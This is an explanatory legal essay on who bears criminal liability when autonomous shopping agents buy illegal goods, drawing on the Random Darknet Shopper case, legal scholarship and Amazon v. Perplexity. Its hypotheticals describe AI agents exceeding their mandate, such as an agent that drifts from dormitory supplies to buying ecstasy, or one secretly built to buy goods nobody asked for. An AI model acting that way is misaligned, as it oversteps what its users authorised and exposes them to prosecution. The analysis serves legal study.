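# Criminal responsibility when an autonomous purchasing agent buys illegal goods

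## What a purchasing agent does, and what makes a purchase a crime

A purchasing agent is software that chooses and pays for goods in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each order. Nearly all goods on sale are legal to buy, but exceptions include illegal drugs, forged passports, and prescription medicines bought without a prescription. Criminal courts have long dealt with people who buy such things or send others to buy them, but they have very little experience with software buyers. A program cannot be imprisoned, so any blame falls on the people and firms involved with it.

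The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent, gives it a goal and funds it. A consumer who uses a shopping assistant is its deployer. The developer builds the model or the agent product and supplies it to deployers. The platform is the marketplace or payment service through which the purchase passes. The fourth party is the seller, whose liability raises no new question because selling ecstasy is the same offence whether the buyer is a person or a program.

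### How far people let agents pay

Handing over the whole purchase is still unusual. Meta's agent Muse, which appeared in September 2026, can compare goods and fill a basket while the shopper does something else. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), it needs separate approval for each purchase, even where the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to some American subscribers in November, also requires approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes a user who reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a face or fingerprint check. On a strict definition, neither product is yet a purchasing agent, but only because of this approval step. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

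Purchasing agents still place few orders, but the number is growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants, puts agent orders over the late-November sales at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million of agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*), compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November. If Meta's approval rule holds outside Britain too, a person approved most of those orders, and the count is weak evidence of how much agents buy unattended.

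Consumers show the same caution in surveys. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions. Gartner (2026), a research firm, asked 322 American consumers whether they would let AI make the purchase decision itself. No more than 11% would, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies.

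### One purchase, step by step

A small firm might set an agent to keep its kitchen stocked with coffee for up to $200 a month. The firm controls the goal and the budget, and it can set other limits too. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is a technical standard for payments by agents, and one of its two modes is for purchases with no human present. In this mode, the user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent then signs each order with its own cryptographic key. AP2's documentation gives the example "buy these tickets when they go on sale". According to the payments company Eco, the limits on payment can cover a budget, a range of amounts, the permitted payees, the dates and the frequency of buying. None of these concerns whether the goods are lawful, although a firm that restricts its agent to three reputable grocers has removed most of the risk of an illegal purchase.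 The seller and the platform see nothing at this stage. A developer will probably hold a copy of the instruction if it hosts the agent on its own servers, but will not if it only published the software.

Next the agent searches. The developer has the most influence at this stage, because its training and built-in rules shape which sites the agent opens and which goods it refuses. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that run everyday errands, includes a sample rule that the agent must not help a user find, buy or transport items prohibited by law, such as drugs, firearms and protected wildlife. The rule appears under a heading about resisting malicious users, so it is aimed at people who ask for illegal goods and may help less when the user didn't ask for them. The deployer could watch the search. Muse, for example, keeps an activity log and lets the user view the session,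 take over the browser or stop the task. But much of the product's appeal is that the user can close the app and leave it to work.

The agent then chooses an item and a seller, and it often chooses badly. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. These errors involved lawful goods (some agents did not ask whether the television had to work for gaming), but they show that agents commonly pick something other than what the person wanted. The seller writes the listing and so controls much of the information the agent relies on. A marketplace decides which sellers to admit and can also block agents, as Amazon does, though it may not always recognise them. According to Forter, the share of agent orders placed through the store's own pages, where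 the software browses and fills in forms much as a shopper would, rose from 15% in early September to 80% in the last week of November. A seller that receives such an order may not know that a program placed it.

Under AP2, the merchant and the payment companies know different things about a purchase. The merchant checks the basket against the deployer's limits. The payment companies check the payment and receive the basket only as a hash, a short code that identifies the contents without disclosing them. So the merchant knows that it sold coffee, while the payment company knows the amount and the payee, and can later confirm which basket it paid for if someone else produces the basket. In a dispute, the signed orders and receipts together serve as evidence of what the user and each of the others saw. All this depends on the seller taking part. A drug dealer who accepts bitcoin signs nothing,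 and the transaction may not involve a payment company.

People become involved again at delivery. The seller posts the goods, a carrier moves them, a customs officer may open them, and someone receives them at the address the deployer supplied. If the agent ran unattended, this can be the first time anyone on the buying side sees what it bought. The developer usually won't hear about the purchase.

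### The guilty act and the guilty mind

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove a guilty act and a guilty mind, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls *actus reus* and *mens rea*. The guilty act is the conduct the offence forbids, such as possessing or importing a drug. The guilty mind is the mental state the offence requires. A customer who unknowingly carries home a packet of ecstasy that a stranger slipped into her shopping bag has the drug but no guilty mind.

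American lawyers usually grade a defendant's guilty state of mind using section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which sets out four levels, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The Code is not itself the law of any state, but many states have borrowed from it. New Hampshire's Criminal Code, for example, uses the same four terms under *General Requirements of Culpability*.

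Collecting a packet of ecstasy from a post office can illustrate all four mental states. A man who collects it because he wants the pills acts purposely, because having them is his conscious object. A courier who does not care about the pills but knows what the packet contains, and collects it for the fee, acts knowingly. If a stranger offers a woman an absurd sum to collect the packet, and she does so despite thinking there is a real chance that it contains drugs, she acts recklessly, because she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Her neighbour acts negligently if he takes the same job without thinking of drugs, when any reasonable person in his place would have thought of them.

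Recklessness differs from negligence in that the defendant is aware of the risk. In both cases the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and the lapse must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so ordinary carelessness is not enough even for negligence. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Many serious offences require more, and according to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly. Strict liability offences require no guilty mind about at least one element. The Code allows them for minor offences that it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended strict liability.

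The knowledge in question is knowledge of facts. Someone who knows that a parcel contains a prescription drug, and that he has no prescription, usually cannot defend himself by saying he did not know that importing it was illegal. Just Security mentions exceptions in regulatory fields such as export controls, where prosecutors may have to show that the defendant knew his act was unlawful.

### Several offences in one parcel

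A single order can give rise to several offences, which begin at different steps. A buyer who has ordered and paid for ecstasy may be guilty of an attempt, even if customs officers seize the parcel before anyone receives it. Importation occurs when the parcel crosses a border, and possession begins when it arrives. Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act only if the holder "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed" or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. A holder who means to pass the pills on commits possession with intent to supply, which American statutes call intent to distribute and punish far more heavily than simple possession. Under federal law, sharing the pills with friends can be enough, even without a sale.

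Each of these offences has its own mental requirement. Attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime, so a person may not be guilty of attempt when the agent pays, but may still commit possession a week later by opening the box, seeing the pills and keeping them. Who is responsible for an agent's purchase therefore depends on the offence.

It also matters why the goods are illegal. Outside licensed research and a few medical programmes, no private buyer can lawfully order ecstasy. A prescription medicine is illegal without the right authorisation, which may be the patient's prescription, the pharmacy's licence or both. Other goods are illegal only for some buyers, such as alcohol for a sixteen-year-old or a gun for an American with a felony conviction. Including a list of banned goods in an agent's rules works well for ecstasy but badly for the rest, because the same product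 can be legal for one customer and illegal for another, and the listing may not show the difference. The sample rule in *Risky-Bench* prohibits controlled psychotropic substances, a category that includes many sleeping tablets that patients buy lawfully every day.

### Four test purchases

The doctrines are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. In each of the four cases that follow, the agent orders and pays with nobody watching, and the parcel reaches the deployer's address. The cases differ mostly in what the deployer asked for.

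In the *instructed purchase*, the deployer tells the agent to buy ecstasy, and the agent finds a seller, pays and gives the delivery address. The deployer's state of mind is clear, since he wants the drug and says so. But he never picked a seller, saw a listing or placed an order, because the agent carried out every step that would normally make up the act of buying.

In the *random purchase*, the deployer gives the agent a weekly allowance and lets it buy anything on a market that he knows sells drugs. One week ecstasy arrives. Something very similar happened in Switzerland, where a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper bought goods for an art exhibition. The deployer in this example didn't choose a drug and may have hoped not to get one, but repeated purchases count against him. If one listing in five is a drug and the agent picks listings at random, the chance that a single purchase is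 a drug is 20%, but the chance that twelve weekly purchases include at least one is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

In the *cheap-medicine purchase*, the deployer asks for the cheapest sleeping tablets, perhaps thinking of a herbal remedy from the chemist, and the agent orders a prescription drug from an unlicensed foreign pharmacy. Pharmacies that bypass doctors are not new. In a 2014 case against the delivery company FedEx, which they later dropped, American prosecutors alleged that online pharmacies had supplied controlled drugs on the basis of a web questionnaire. An agent told to minimise price and told nothing about licences could easily end up at such a site. Of the four purchases, this seems the most likely to happen to an ordinary household.

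The *dormitory purchase* is a hypothetical from *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article by the law professors Abbott and Sarch. An agent that improves through machine learning buys necessities for college dormitories, at first only from Amazon. It learns from users' posts that other sites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" more broadly than its programmers did. Eventually it buys ecstasy, in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. The example assumes that the purchase was unforeseeable, and how often real cases would meet that condition is open to doubt. An agent that could navigate any shop's pages was speculative in 2019, but most of the agent orders in Forter's count now happen that way. The move away from Amazon would therefore surprise nobody today, although the move from bedding to ecstasy would still be surprising. Abbott and Sarch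 use the example to lead up to what they call a hard AI crime, a harm that would be a crime if a person caused it, but for which no identifiable person had the guilty mind.

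## A bot that bought ecstasy for an art exhibition

The random purchase resembles a Swiss case that began in late 2014, when the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, let a program shop on an illegal online market and exhibited whatever it bought in a gallery. Scholars still cite the case as an example of software breaking the law. Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, describes the program as "created but not controlled" by the two artists. That understates their role, because they chose the market, the budget and the delivery address, and kept the program running after the drugs arrived.

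### How the Random Darknet Shopper worked

The artists' bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, received $100 in bitcoin every Wednesday. According to Eveleth (2015), in *My robot bought illegal drugs*, it then went through the goods on Agora and picked one at random. Agora was a market on the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. The program paid the seller and supplied a delivery address, and the goods came by post. Lackman (2016), in *Random Darknet Shopper*, describes the choice as blind, except that the price had to be below $100.

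CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) reports that a person typed in Agora's captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, for the program. Nobody approved the individual orders, so the Shopper still fits the definition of a purchasing agent, but only barely, because its goal amounted to buying something for under $100.

The random choice had an artistic purpose. Weisskopf told Eveleth that the pair had become interested in how people trust strangers they cannot identify, and that a market suited the subject because buyers have to send money and hope the goods arrive. They wanted a sample of what the darknet sells, and choosing listings at random is a sensible way to get one.

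The goods went on display at the Kunst Halle St. Gallen in a group exhibition about the darknet that ran from 18 October 2014 to 11 January 2015. Lackman names a set of fire-brigade master keys as the first purchase. TechRadar's *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online* lists items including fake Diesel jeans, a fake Louis Vuitton handbag, 200 Chesterfield cigarettes, a Sprite can with a hole for hiding cash and a collection of *Lord of the Rings* e-books. The bot also bought a scan of a Hungarian passport.

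In early November, ten yellow ecstasy tablets, which had cost $48, arrived in a padded envelope. According to the artists' post about the delivery, quoted in Next Nature (2015), the seller had vacuum-sealed the tablets in foil and put them inside a DVD case so that an x-ray would show a DVD. The artists added the tablets to the exhibition and let the program keep running. When CoinDesk described the delivery on 13 November, the Shopper had bought eight items and had four weeks left to run.

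### Seizure, release and a dispute about the count

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized the work and everything the program had bought. According to the artists, quoted in Sophos (2015), the aim was to protect third parties from the drugs by destroying them. Officials confiscated a computer and some exhibits, much as they might take a dealer's phone and scales, though journalists enjoyed the idea that the Swiss had arrested a robot. The tablets had been on public view for about two months by then, in a gallery that Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* places next door to a police station, so the prosecutors may well have chosen to let the show finish.

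In mid-April the authorities returned everything except the ecstasy. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, quotes the artists' announcement that the authorities had unsealed the tablets, found MDMA (the drug in ecstasy) and destroyed them. The artists wrote that they and the program had been "cleared of all charges". Vice reports that prosecutors never charged them, though the pair expected a possession charge for three months. The difference matters little in practice, because a final Swiss order discontinuing a case has the same force as an acquittal. Jesus.ch's *Strafverfahren gegen christliche Schule und Gemeinde eingestellt* mentions this rule in its report on an unrelated St. Gallen investigation.

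Accounts conflict over how many of the purchases were illegal. Vice counts thirteen items, twelve of them legal, and The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* also reports that the authorities treated everything except the ecstasy as legitimate. Thirteen looks like a miscount. Eveleth and The Glass Room's exhibition page, *Random Darknet Shopper*, both give twelve. The page dates the seventh purchase to 5 November. At one purchase a week, the bot would have made eight by 13 November and twelve by mid-December, which agrees with CoinDesk.

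It is harder to believe that the other eleven were all legal. They included counterfeit clothes, the passport scan and cigarettes that CoinDesk calls contraband, and Lackman writes of "many illegal items". The most likely explanation is that reporters took the return of the goods as a finding that they were lawful. A prosecutor can return a fake handbag because it endangers nobody or isn't worth a case, without deciding that ordering it was legal. For some of the items, much also depends on what the holder does with them. A passport scan displayed as a curiosity becomes evidence of fraud if the holder uses it to apply for a bank account.

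### What the prosecutor excused

The press learned the prosecutor's reasons from the artists' blog, which gave them in English. The prosecutor stated that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate" about the questions the exhibition raised. The prosecutor also reasoned that the interest in those questions outweighed a small danger that the drugs might harm someone, and so justified exhibiting them.

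A justification of this kind is needed only when someone has done what the offence forbids. A man who smashes his neighbour's window to reach a child in a fire, for example, has deliberately damaged property but had good enough reason. By weighing public debate against danger, the prosecutor appears to have accepted that somebody possessed the ecstasy, and the artists are the obvious candidates.

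The published reasons do not cover the purchase itself. In most European countries, buying illegal drugs is a separate offence from possessing them, and the program carried out the purchase. Vice reads the decision as finding that the artists were responsible but protected by artistic freedom. That is a fair reading on possession, but the published wording does not settle who bought the tablets. The prosecutor did not need to decide that question, having already found sufficient reason to drop the case.

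Artistic freedom therefore protected the artists from prosecution, and they had planned to rely on it. The Swiss constitution protects the freedom of art, and according to Eveleth, a lawyer told the artists before they started that this lets artists breach certain laws. The extent of this protection is uncertain, and Smoljo himself told Vice that he doubted the authorities could let artists buy drugs as a general practice. The Washington Times (2015) reports other reasons that the Swiss official Thomas Hansjakob gave CNBC: the artists had kept the drugs safe and intended neither to sell nor to consume them. An artist who handed out the tablets at the opening would have met neither condition. The authorities dropped the case but still destroyed the ecstasy, so the justification for exhibiting it for about two months did not entitle the artists to keep it.

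Few deployers could use this defence. A household whose agent orders sleeping tablets from an unlicensed pharmacy could not claim to be contributing to a public debate, and neither could a firm whose agent restocks its kitchen. In their cases, the first question would be who made the purchase, which the prosecutor did not address here.

### Owners who denied possession

Smoljo first answered that question by telling the Guardian, in remarks that Splinter reprinted, that the artists legally owned the drugs and that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". Weisskopf sounded quite different when she told Vice that "we never possessed the drugs", a few weeks before the prosecutor's decision, when a possession charge was still possible. She said possession usually means that the police found drugs in somebody's pockets.

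Both statements could be true, because owning a thing is different from possessing it. Someone who lends a friend a bicycle still owns it. According to CoinDesk, the envelope of ecstasy went to the Kunst Halle, and the tablets stayed there in a display case. The World (2015) and Vice agree with CoinDesk, but Eveleth writes that the parcels went to the artists' studio, which would weaken Weisskopf's point. If CoinDesk's account is right, the gallery had at least as much physical control over the drugs as the artists did.

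However, Weisskopf's test is too narrow. People can possess drugs that are in a place they control or that someone else holds for them, and the artists decided to display the tablets. The Model Penal Code's test of knowing control does not apply in Switzerland, but the artists would probably meet it, since they wrote publicly about the tablets on the day of delivery and left them on display until January.

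Smoljo's statement also claims too much. The artists are the natural people to question because they ran the code, but running it does not by itself prove a guilty mind, and an owner who accepts responsibility for "everything" a program does may be accepting blame for things he could not have expected. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, focused on the artists' state of mind. He told Splinter that they presumably wanted contraband because it would make the installation more exciting. He thought that wanting it was no crime, but that deliberately leaving the program on the darknet until it bought some "seems hard to distinguish from intent". The artists also let the program keep buying for weeks after the ecstasy arrived, which strengthens his point, at least for any illegal goods among the later purchases.

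### Did the program itself commit a crime?

Lagioia and Sartor (2019) use the case in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* to ask whether software can meet the conditions the law sets for a human offender. They divide the question into the guilty act, the guilty mind and responsibility, by which they mean the capacity to respond to reasons.

Lagioia and Sartor think the program clearly performed the guilty act. An older theory defined an act as a willed movement of the body, which would exclude software. They reject it, partly because some offences, such as possession, punish a state of affairs and require no movement. They add that a sleepwalker can carry out the outward part of a crime, even though no court should punish him for it. On their view, the guilty act requires only this outward part, which for the offence of buying drugs is taking part in an agreement to buy them. The program placed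 the order and sent the payment, so on this view it bought the drugs.

One difficulty is that the program had no legal standing to be a party to an agreement. It seems at least as natural to describe the artists as the buyers and the program as their means of buying, just as someone who orders through a website is the buyer even though the website transmits the order. Lagioia and Sartor allow for something like this when they discuss the people involved, and their account of the guilty act does not exclude it.

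Their account of the guilty mind is more demanding. They divide awareness into three stages: perceiving the facts, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next. Their example of the perceiving stage is the Shopper, which reads prices off web pages. For intention, they adopt the philosopher Michael Bratman's model, in which a system holds beliefs and goals and commits to a plan based on them. On this model, a program told to find a music track at the lowest price within fifteen minutes ends its search believing that a certain seller is cheapest, and then intends to buy from that seller. They conclude that software built this way can have the mental states relevant to criminal law.

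On Lagioia and Sartor's model, the Shopper could have intended to buy ecstasy only if it believed that the listing offered ecstasy and had a plan that depended on that belief. It was apparently not built this way, and it would have made the same choice if the seller had advertised socks at the same price. Perhaps for this reason, Lagioia and Sartor do not attribute a guilty mind to the actual program, and instead consider variations with different degrees of understanding.

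According to Lagioia and Sartor, a system must also be able to recognise legal rules and see how punishment would affect its interests before it can be held responsible. They do not require moral feeling, because courts generally hold psychopaths responsible without it. Even a system that met every condition could not be convicted today, since criminal law does not impose duties on software. Lagioia and Sartor discuss changing this, but say they are not arguing for it under present arrangements.

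So in each of their five variations on the case, any punishment falls on people, and its extent depends on what those people had in mind:

| What the artists had in mind | Result, according to Lagioia and Sartor |
|---|---|
| They intend or know that the program will buy drugs, and it has no guilty mind | They are the offenders, and the program is an innocent agent |
| They intend or know it, and the program has a guilty mind too | They are accomplices, but nobody can punish the program |
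| They take an unreasonable risk without intending the purchase | They are liable only if the offence covers recklessness or negligence |
| They plan a drug purchase, and the program also buys weapons | They are liable for the drugs, and for the weapons if that was a probable consequence |
| They neither intend the purchase nor take an unreasonable risk | No person is liable, except perhaps for damages |

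In the third variation, Lagioia and Sartor criticise the artists for setting no limits on the goods or the sites. But they assume there that the artists had not anticipated an offence, and the real artists had. Weisskopf told Eveleth that they saw a lawyer beforehand because many things on such markets are obviously not for sale elsewhere on the internet. This brings the real case closer to the first variation, particularly in Switzerland, where foreseeing a result and accepting it can count as intent.

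The last variation is a hard AI crime. Damages would do little to fill the gap there, as Lagioia and Sartor point out, because nobody lost money when the Shopper bought ecstasy, so no victim could sue.

### Why a random picker is a weak test

Weisskopf told Eveleth that the program was "not an intelligent piece of software, absolutely not," and that it could not learn. Visitors still looked at the twelve purchases and tried to work out the shopper's personality.

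Nobody could have predicted which listing the Shopper would pick in a given week, but this randomness did not make it autonomous. The artists set the odds by choosing the market, the price limit and the number of draws, and they could have worked out the chance of receiving drugs by counting the listings. An agent that reads descriptions and compares sellers may recognise ecstasy and refuse it, misread the listing, or conclude that its user wants ecstasy, and the deployer cannot predict which by counting listings. The agent in the dormitory purchase is unpredictable in this way, so we can learn very little about it from the Shopper.

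The Shopper case also doesn't help settle how to divide blame between developer and deployer, because the artists were both. A consumer who uses a shopping assistant today did not write it and usually cannot inspect it.

Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, told Eveleth he thought most robots were like an electric drill, where the law looks for fault in the owner or the manufacturer. He compared software that learns to a dog. An owner cannot control everything a dog does but is responsible for the harm it does if harm was foreseeable, even if the particular bite was not. Lagioia and Sartor doubt that the law on animals is enough for AI, because software can do things no animal can, such as make contracts, and can pursue a much wider range of criminal aims. The drill is the better comparison for the Shopper, which, unlike a dog, had no inclinations of its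 own.

### Bacteria by post and a threat on Twitter

The American artist Steven Kurtz was prosecuted for almost four years, even though he kept bacteria for his art. Kurtz was an art professor at the University at Buffalo and co-founder of the group Critical Art Ensemble. *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges* (Beebe and Herbeck, 2008) reports that when his wife died of heart failure at home in 2004, the bacteria prompted a federal investigation into whether he was a terrorist. He was eventually charged with much less. *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (CAA News, 2008) lists two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud, over $256 worth of harmless bacteria that he had obtained from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh.

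On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008), a release from Kurtz's side, explains that this meant the government's allegations would not amount to a crime even if they were all true. The Justice Department did not appeal within the thirty days allowed.

Kurtz therefore won for almost the opposite reason to the Swiss artists. The St. Gallen prosecutor accepted that there was ecstasy in the gallery but found its presence justified. Arcara found that the government had not described an offence, so he did not need to decide whether art could excuse one. The word "precedent-setting" in the release overstates the ruling's effect, because a single federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Any lesson in it concerns fraud law, and no software chose anything in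 Kurtz's case.

In an Amsterdam case, the software arguably did choose its output. In February 2015 police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a Dutch software developer, about a tweet by his Twitter bot that read "I seriously want to kill people" and referred to an upcoming event in the city. The bot recombined pieces of van der Goot's own tweets at random, and Digital Journal's *Police question man after Twitter bot makes death threats* adds that it was replying to another bot at the time. He deleted the bot at the request of the police. Much of the story comes from his own tweets, and Digital Journal acknowledged that it might be a hoax. The reports mention no charge.

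Naked Security's *Robot tweets "I seriously want to kill people", prompts police response* reports that someone else had developed the bot. Van der Goot, though a programmer by trade, had only deployed it, but the police still went to him first. QC Voices compares the case with the Shopper and observes that in both the programmers took responsibility, voluntarily or otherwise. The cases are less alike than that suggests, because although both programs worked at random, hardly anyone who scrambles his old tweets expects a death threat, whereas anyone who buys at random on Agora should expect something illegal. The pool that the program draws from is what matters, and the artists chose Agora knowing what was sold there.

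None of this has much value as precedent. The Swiss order protects Weisskopf and Smoljo from a second prosecution over the same facts, but it is one prosecutor's decision, which no court reviewed on its merits, and another prosecutor could charge the next artist. The Amsterdam police made no legal ruling. The two European cases are better evidence of where an investigation starts. The parcel had an address on it and the account had an owner, so the authorities went to the people who ran the programs. They confiscated the one in St. Gallen and had the one in Amsterdam deleted. Neither case shows whom a court would convict, and both involved people whom a prosecutor had little reason to pursue. Weisskopf told Vice that a trial would have been "really interesting", though she also said that an artist's job is to produce art, not to go to court.

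## Whether the software's purchase counts as a person's act

The St. Gallen prosecutor dropped the case without deciding who had bought the ecstasy. A court that had to decide could attribute a program's order to a person in either of two ways. It could treat the program as a tool, like a telephone, so that the person using it makes the purchase himself. Or it could treat the program as an innocent agent, like a duped human messenger. An innocent agent carries out a forbidden act without guilt because another person caused them to, and the law treats that other person as the offender.

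Both routes usually attribute the purchase to the same person, but they can fail for different reasons. The tool route requires that somebody was using the software, which is harder to say when the program was left alone for a month. The innocent-agent route requires an intermediary that the law recognises, and some legal systems recognise only humans.

Criminal courts have treated unattended machines as tools of the people who set them up. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian had wired a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a sixteen-year-old intruder in the face while the owner was out. The state's supreme court upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. The dispute was over whether he could defend his garage that way, not whether the shot was his act. Unlike a trap gun, a purchasing agent chooses among goods and sellers, and a recent American ruling bears on whether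 that difference matters.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case about lawful goods, on 4 August 2026. But the statute behind it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a criminal law that also lets victims sue, and the same words govern both kinds of case. The Act punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who accesses the computer when software does the shopping.

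Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes how the agent works. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction for the next step, which the Assistant carries out on the page. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that the judges thought the clearest description of the process came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, and that Amazon's and Perplexity's accounts were both consistent with it.

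Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want the company's AI products in its store. It later sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried technical blocks. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that software sends to a website to identify itself, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

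On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order for a claimant who seems likely to win at trial. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission and that the permission of Amazon's customers could not replace it. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later, pending appeal.

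Chesney's reasoning assumed that Perplexity, not the user, was entering the store. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a rival social network liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had withdrawn permission, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the access. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) explains that this view treats the software company like a friend whom the user sends to a shop, and who needs the shopkeeper's permission to enter. On the competing view, the company is an extension of the user, like the browser she already shops with.

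### "A tool, not a person"

The three appeal judges took the competing view and cancelled the injunction. Following the Supreme Court, they read "access" as entering a computer system, and they concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's. Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon directly. The judges reasoned that Perplexity had not entered through the Assistant either, because the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the user accesses Amazon's computers with its help.

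Amazon had tried to prevent this result with an argument about innocent agents. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon's brief, which compared Perplexity to a bomber who says "I didn't send that mail bomb, the postman did". The developer is the offender in this comparison, and the user is the unwitting postman. Perplexity replied that users switch the Assistant on and tell it what to do, whereas a postman only delivers. That seems right for a user who asks for a particular pair of headphones. Amazon's comparison would fit much better if a developer had secretly built its agent to buy things no user had asked for.

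The judges cited section 921 of the federal criminal code, which defines "whoever" to include individuals, companies and other associations. They borrowed this definition from the chapter on firearms for a hacking case, but it would apply directly if an agent ordered a gun for someone whom federal law bars from having one.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses their worry about ordinary users. If Perplexity were the intruder, a shopper who told the Assistant to look for headphones might have helped it break in, and prosecutors could charge her with conspiracy or aiding the offence. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to such charges.

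The same reasoning works against someone whose agent buys drugs. Treating the shopper as the person who enters the store protected her because she has an account and is entitled to enter. The deployer isn't entitled to order ecstasy, so treating him as the person who orders it brings him closer to the offence. The rule of lenity would do little for him, since it is clear who counts as a buyer.

The ruling is also weak on causation. Amazon had sued under a similar California statute too, which covers anyone who causes unauthorised access. The judges accepted that this statute might define access more broadly, but held that the claim also failed because the user causes the access. But more than one party can cause the same access. The user says what she wants and Perplexity's servers choose each step, and the summaries of the opinion give no reason why only the user's contribution should count.

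### What the ruling left open

The judges limited their holding to the hacking statute and the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity might owe damages on some other basis, or whether, on different facts, a developer could have enough control over its agent to count as entering the store itself. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to set terms of service for its customers, so a shopper who uses an agent there may still be in breach of contract. The phrase "however advanced the Assistant currently is" seems to leave room for a different answer about later software, and the law firm ZwillGen expects it to become harder to distinguish a tool from an independent service.

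Wu mainly objects that the ruling depends on where the software runs. Many agents now run on the developer's servers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer. He would ask instead whom the agent was acting for, and would treat the developer as a separate party only when it used the session for its own purposes. This follows American agency law, which regards programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

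For an illegal purchase, the location of the software matters much less than it did to Amazon. Entering a computer is something a particular machine does, so it makes sense to ask which machine did it. But a man who orders ecstasy by telephone is the buyer wherever the telephone exchange is, and he is still the buyer if an agent on a server in Oregon places the order for him. The purpose the developer designed the agent for does matter. The law blog internetcases draws a principle from copyright cases that could apply here: a company that builds a system to produce the unlawful result may be responsible for it even though a customer pressed the button. A general shopping assistant is unlikely to meet that description, but an agent built to shop on drug markets would.

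Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case *en banc*, before a larger group of its judges. Amazon argued that the panel had reviewed Chesney's order by the wrong standard, and that the ruling would "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

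The case continues before the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something Perplexity told the judges. Their ruling rests largely on what those servers do and don't do, so it would be much weaker if Amazon proved this.

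### The Morris worm had no user

Unlike a Comet user, who is normally at the keyboard and has just asked for something, the deployer of a purchasing agent may be asleep when it buys something. An older case under the same hacking statute suggests that such absence makes little difference.

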